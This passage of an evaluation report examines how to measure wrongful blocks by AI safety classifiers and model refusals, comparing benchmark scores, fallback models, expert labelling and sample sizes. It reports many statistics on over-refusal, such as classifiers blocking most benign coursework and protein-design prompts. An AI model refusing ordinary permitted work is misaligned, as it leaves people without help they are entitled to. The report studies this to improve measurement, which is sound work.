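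If Opus 4.8 answers a question that Fable 5 blocks, that is some evidence, but not proof, that the question has nothing to do with weapons. Opus 4.8 is a better control than a model with no safeguards, which would help with a weapon, because it has a filter of its own. According to the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic has deployed classifiers against harmful chemical and biological use with all its recent frontier models. But Opus 4.8's filter is narrower than Fable 5's, and Anthropic's argument for the broader filter is that Fable 5 is more capable, so a request could be safe for Opus 4.8 to answer and less safe for Fable 5. This makes no difference for a question with a one-letter answer, but it might for a request to design a viral shell.

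Evaluators also can't use a control model to establish how the blocks affected the score. If Opus 4.8 gets nearly all the blocked questions right, Fable 5 probably would too, but that is an assumption.

*RefusalBench* tests each model on three versions of every protein-design task, each with a different target. The researchers fixed the prompts before testing any model, and checked that the three sets did not differ significantly in length and that no technical keyword appeared in only one set. They also included five script-writing tasks as a control, expecting well-calibrated models to refuse almost none of them. Anthropic's models nevertheless refused about a quarter of the benign requests for scripts and protocols. By the researchers' reasoning, refusals of the scripting tasks point to a general sensitivity to biology, beyond any caution about protein design.

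### Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, so any difference between their scores should come from the safeguards or chance. Anthropic's June 2026 system card has comparable scores for both on at least five benchmarks. Fable 5's scores include answers that Opus 4.8 gave after a block.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Difference in points | Opus 4.8 | Block rate implied by the difference |
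|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 | 88.6% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 | 69.2% | 3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 | 82.7% | 70% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0.0 | 83.4% | 0% |
| Toolathlon (using office and business software) | 61.7% | 61.7% | 0.0 | 59.9% | 0% |

The last column is a calculation that an evaluator might be tempted to make. If the classifiers block a share *b* of the tasks, Mythos 5 would succeed on a share *u* of those, and Opus 4.8 succeeds on a share *f*, then

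Mythos 5 score − Fable 5 score = *b*(*u* − *f*).

Using each model's overall score for *u* and *f* gives an estimated *b* of 70% on Terminal-Bench, but Anthropic's own count was 20.9%. A difference in scores is therefore a poor way to estimate a block rate.

A difference of zero doesn't show that the classifiers blocked nothing. Opus 4.8 is less than two points behind Mythos 5 on the last two benchmarks, so the classifiers could block a quarter of those tasks and lower the score by less than half a point. On LatchBio's SingleCellBench, a set of 195 data-analysis problems, Mythos 5 scored 59.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 58.2%. Even if Fable 5's classifiers had blocked every problem, its fallback-assisted score would have been only about one point lower than Mythos 5's.

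Models with equal averages can also differ on individual tasks. On Toolathlon, each model made three attempts at each of 108 tasks, and the published rates correspond to 200 successes in 324 attempts for both. Mythos 5 solved more tasks on all three attempts (63 versus 60), but Fable 5 solved more at least once (74 versus 72). Occasional blocks could make Fable 5 less consistent, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

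The classifiers seldom interfere with most of the benchmarks in the table. Anthropic gives no scores for Fable 5 in the system card's life-science section, on GPQA Diamond or on its cybersecurity tests. It does mention a drop on LAB-Bench FigQA, which asks about figures from biology papers, and attributes it to the biology classifiers flagging the images. Mythos 5 scored 88.9% on that test without tools, but Anthropic doesn't give Fable 5's score. The small differences in the table therefore suggest that the classifiers have little effect on programming, but they provide almost no information about the effect on biology.

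GPQA Diamond allows a rough comparison. Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5, which were 93.2% with fallback and 55.6% when blocks counted as failures. These are 0.9 and 38.5 points below Mythos 5. If the classifiers blocked 40% of the questions and Fable 5 is at least as good on them as the fallback model, Opus 4.8, then Fable 5 would score between 93.2% and 95.6% without the classifiers. The Mythos 5 score falls within that range, which is some reassurance that outsiders can estimate the unfiltered score reasonably well when the fallback model is strong.

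Comparisons across test setups can be badly misleading, however. On OfficeQA Pro, a test on US Treasury documents, the system card lists scores of 67.1% for Mythos 5 and 57.9% for Fable 5. The setups differed too much to attribute this gap to the safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the documents as extracted text, while the data company Databricks gave them to Fable 5 as images. Opus 4.8 scored 18 points lower in Databricks's setup than in Anthropic's. Anthropic also had safety classifiers running during its Mythos 5 test.

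Removing the classifiers also leaves the model's own refusals in place. Anthropic saw some reluctance on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks even in a version built without the usual harmlessness training. An evaluator with access to the unfiltered model would learn most by sending it the blocked items and reading the answers. This measures *u* directly and lets specialists judge the withheld answers as well as the questions.

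### Who can test without the classifiers

Anthropic can run this comparison at any time, and some government institutes probably can too. Anthropic states that all the cyber capability results in its system card, including those from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, come from Mythos 5 with safeguards off. The institute has also tried to break Fable 5's safeguards, so it has worked with the model both with and without them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the June and the July safeguards, according to Anthropic. These tests measured how dangerous the model is and how hard the safeguards are to get around. Counting wrongful blocks would have required harmless items, and Anthropic doesn't mention any such count by either organization.

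Companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software, can also use Mythos 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's page for developers, describes Mythos 5 as having none of the classifiers that decline requests. According to the launch announcement, however, Anthropic lifts only the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners, and it planned to lift only the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers. A Glasswing partner running a biology exam on Mythos 5 might therefore still trigger a biology classifier. Anyone who reports an "unfiltered" score should name the safeguards that were off.

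Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. A biologist in the program could send the same questions to the public Fable model and the matching Mythos model. Questions that only the public model's classifiers blocked would show the effect of the stricter rules. The comparison would understate the total number of false positives because it would miss those that both sets of classifiers blocked. No such comparison appears to be public yet.

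Evaluators with private test questions have a separate problem, because Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined in June to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because this would have exposed its private questions. Access to Mythos 5 would not have avoided this exposure.

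### Specialists who don't know what the classifier did

Neither comparison shows whether a block was wrongful. Someone has to judge the items, preferably specialists who don't know which ones the classifier blocked. A virologist who knows that Anthropic blocked a question may look for a danger in it, or may be too quick to judge it harmless after losing a week's work to the same classifier.

The specialists need to label some of the answered items too. Labelling only the blocked ones gives the number of false positives but not the number of benign items, and the rate needs both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier blocks 300 of 1,000 items. Specialists label a random 50 from each group, mixed together, and judge 45 of the blocked items and 49 of the answered ones to be benign. Scaling up gives about 270 benign items among the 300 blocked and 686 among the 700 answered. The false-positive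 rate is then

270 / (270 + 686) = 28%.

Labelling the items before the test is simpler, because the labellers cannot yet know which ones will be blocked. *BioTIER*, whose prompts went through three rounds of expert review, comes closest to this among the biology benchmarks. No published test of Fable 5 seems to have had specialists label the blocked questions without knowing they had been blocked.

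This method depends on specialists agreeing with one another. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the labels were random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. *RefusalBench*, which used alpha to check three judge models, cites 0.667 as the recommended minimum for even tentative conclusions. For school biology, specialists would have no trouble reaching that. For gene drives or toxin-binding proteins they might not, and the evaluator should then give a range of false-positive rates, from the strictest labeller to the most lenient.

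A harder objection is that evaluators label each item separately. A dangerous project can consist of steps that look harmless individually, and a developer may want to block some of them. This objection has force for research requests but very little for an exam, because answers to multiple-choice questions about subjects like giraffes don't help anyone build a weapon.

### Counting blocks in the logs

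Reading the API's stop reason is easy and doesn't require interpreting the replies. It gives the flag rate almost exactly, except that it also counts model refusals that share the same stop reason. Without such a signal, evaluators have to classify the replies themselves. *RefusalBench* used three judge models for this and took the most restrictive label when all three disagreed, which tends to raise refusal rates.

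How testers detect blocks depends on the product. According to Anthropic, fallback is always on in some Claude interfaces and users can't change it. Testers there never see a refusal, so they will undercount blocks unless they count fallbacks. They can also overcount blocks when several agents work together. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that one block can halt the session that started the agent and so look like several failed tasks.

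A log shows which items were blocked but not whether they were benign. Counting blocks still works well when specialists have already approved the items as benign, because the false-positive rate is then the number of blocked items divided by the number approved. Running the blocked items on a control model guards against faults in the setup. Most evaluators should use this combination, which needs no special access. They need the unfiltered model only to measure how blocking affects the score, and even without it, the strict and fallback-assisted scores often give a usable range.

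### How many items a test needs

For a false-positive rate near *p*, the number of independent items needed to estimate it to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

With *p* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.05, this gives 369 items. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many. Showing that a classifier rarely fires also takes hundreds of items. By the Wilson method, an evaluator would need about 380 items with no blocks to bring the upper limit on the rate down to 1%.

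GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, too few to reach 370. An evaluator who sends all 198 knows the block rate on GPQA Diamond, apart from any randomness in the classifier. She needs the margin of error only to generalize to graduate science questions as a whole.

Sending each item several times adds little precision, because the classifier usually treats the same text the same way. Suppose an evaluator sends 74 items five times each, for 370 runs, and the correlation between runs of the same item is 0.9. Those runs are worth about 80 independent items, so the margin of error is nearly 11 points instead of the 5 that 370 independent items would give. Even an unlimited number of repeats would be worth only 82 items. A few repeats are still useful for finding out how consistent the classifier is, but after that the money is better spent on new questions.

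Testing too few models can make an estimate imprecise, just as testing too few questions can. *RefusalBench* estimates that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as elsewhere. Grouping the results by prompt gives a 95% interval of 15 to 30, but grouping them by model gives 6 to 78, because the test included only four Anthropic models. The wider interval is the relevant one for claims about Anthropic's models in general.

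### Why a rate needs a date

Anthropic can change a classifier overnight without changing the model or its name. Fable 5 had at least four sets of safeguards in its first two months. Within days of the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard on AI development with a visible one, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. A stricter cyber classifier in July increased wrongful blocks on coding, and a narrower biology classifier in August reduced them on biology, so an old false-positive rate may be higher or lower than the current one.

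The blog Rentier Digital reports that the developers of the coding benchmark BridgeBench reran it the day after Fable 5 returned in July, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Nine of 12 TypeScript debugging tasks had switched to Opus 4.8, and the developers scored those as zero. If the score were an average of those 12 tasks, the other three would have needed to average 104, so something else must have counted towards it. Twelve tasks are also too few for a reliable rate, but the direction agrees with Mercor's larger test, where debugging declined most after the same change.

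Fallback-assisted scores also change over time, because Anthropic sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8 in June but was sending them to Opus 5 by August. An evaluator who repeated a June test in late August would be testing a different classifier and a different fallback model under the same name, Fable 5.

Evaluators should report the harness, including the system prompt and connected tools, along with the test date. Mike Famulare, the disease modeller, reported that his sessions switched to Opus 4.8 when he typed "Hello". The software vendor Hyrax (2026) interprets his report as showing that the names of connected tools and the vocabulary of the system prompt can trigger the classifier, whatever the user wants. If so, two laboratories could send the same question on the same day and get different results because one of them has a tool with "genome" in its name.

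Evaluators can check whether a classifier changed during a test by sending a fixed panel of about 50 items before and after it. If the classifier hasn't changed, nearly all the results should match. If eight items go from answered to blocked and none goes the other way, the evaluator knows that her main result combines two versions of the classifier, because chance would produce such a one-sided change less than 1% of the time.

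### The cases side by side

Rows with no standard for what counts as "benign" show flag rates rather than false-positive rates. The figures for Opus 4.7, LatchBio's test of Fable 5.1 and MedQA may include some refusals by the model itself rather than the classifier.

| System | Date | Items | Standard of "benign" | Rate | Effect on score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (chemical weapons) | 2025 | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | None | 0.38 points added | Not applicable | Anthropic |
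| Same | 2025 | GPQA chemistry questions | Written policy | 26% | Strict score at most 74% | Anthropic |
| Redesigned classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 traffic | December 2025 | One month of traffic | None | 0.05% | Not applicable | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 | 2026, launch classifier | 45 MMLU coursework questions | Ordinary coursework | 71% | Not reported | Anonymous testers |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 198 GPQA Diamond questions | None | 38–44%, inferred | 93.2% with fallback, 55.6% strict | Vals AI |
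| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 445 Terminal-Bench runs | None | 21% | 88.0% unfiltered, 84.3% with fallback | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 1,273 MedQA questions | Medical exam questions | 17% | 96.6% answered-only, 79.7% strict | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 267 Terminal-Bench runs | None | 9% | 85.0% with fallback, 79.0% strict | Vals AI |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 262 SRE Bench tasks | None | 74% | 22.9% with fallback, 10.7% strict | Vals AI |
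| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | SpatialBench-Verified tasks | Not stated | 17% in Claude Code, 49% in Pi | Not reported | LatchBio |
| Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 47 protein-design prompts | Human target with no biosecurity flag | 77% | Not applicable | *RefusalBench* |
| Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 144 biology prompts | Agreement among specialists | 21% | Not applicable | *BioTIER* |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Routine biology tasks | Methods from published work | 40% | Not reported | Wintermute and colleagues |
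| Llama Guard 4 | 2026 | 40 routine biology tasks | Methods from published work | 55% | Not applicable | LatchBio |

The widest gap is between ordinary traffic and specialised items. Both traffic figures are below half a percent, while the technical items in the table range from 9% to 77%. The 2025 classifiers give the best comparison because the same system was tested on both. They blocked graduate chemistry questions at nearly 70 times the rate of the extra blocks they added on Claude.ai. Rates were low on MMLU's chemistry questions in 2025 and its computer-security questions in 2026, so not every exam has a high false-positive rate.

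In security, questions about concepts are less likely to be flagged than practical tasks, since the cyber classifier seems to react mainly to commands and code. This was not the case in biology, at least at Fable 5's launch, because Anthropic deliberately made the biology classifier cover nearly the whole subject, including textbook questions. Anthropic's August update was meant to let educational questions through, so the same may now be true of biology.

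Long tasks give a classifier more chances to fire, but subject matter affects the block rate more than length does. In June, Fable 5's classifiers blocked single GPQA questions at about twice the rate of Terminal-Bench runs, even though each run can take many turns. The late blocks on ExploitBench suggest that length matters most when the subject looks dangerous.

Anthropic's headline figures are much lower than outsiders' figures, mostly because the company's announcements describe average customers, while outside testers choose subjects where they expect false positives. Anthropic's own measurements in the table, 26% on GPQA chemistry and 21% on Terminal-Bench, are in line with what outsiders found on similar material, which gives little reason to think either side is wrong. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims of improvement, such as the 85% fall in biology fallbacks, because the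 company hasn't published the requests behind them.

The estimated rate also depends a good deal on which benign items evaluators choose. Opus 4.7's rates of 77% and 21% both come from benign biology prompts, so neither is the model's false-positive rate for biology as a whole.

### What a test report should state

A reader needs the following to interpret a score from a guarded model:

- the model, the date of each run, and the product or cloud platform that served it;
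- the harness and its version, with the system prompt and any connected tools;
- whether fallback was on, and which model answered after a block;
- how the evaluator detected blocks, and how many might be refusals by the model itself;
- the number of different items, with repeats given separately;
- who judged the items benign, by what standard, and whether they knew which ones the classifier had blocked;
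- the strict score and, if there was a fallback, the fallback-assisted score;
- the list of blocked items, or the block rate by subject if the questions are secret.

Most of this information fits in a few lines, as in this invented example: "On 14 July 2026, we sent 400 undergraduate biology questions once each to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, with no system prompt or tools and with fallback off. Two biologists had judged all the questions benign before the test. The API returned 160 refusals (40%, 95% interval 35–45%), all in the category 'bio'. Opus 4.8 answered all 160 of those questions. Fable 5 got 95% of the 240 questions it answered right, so its strict score was 57% (228 of 400)."
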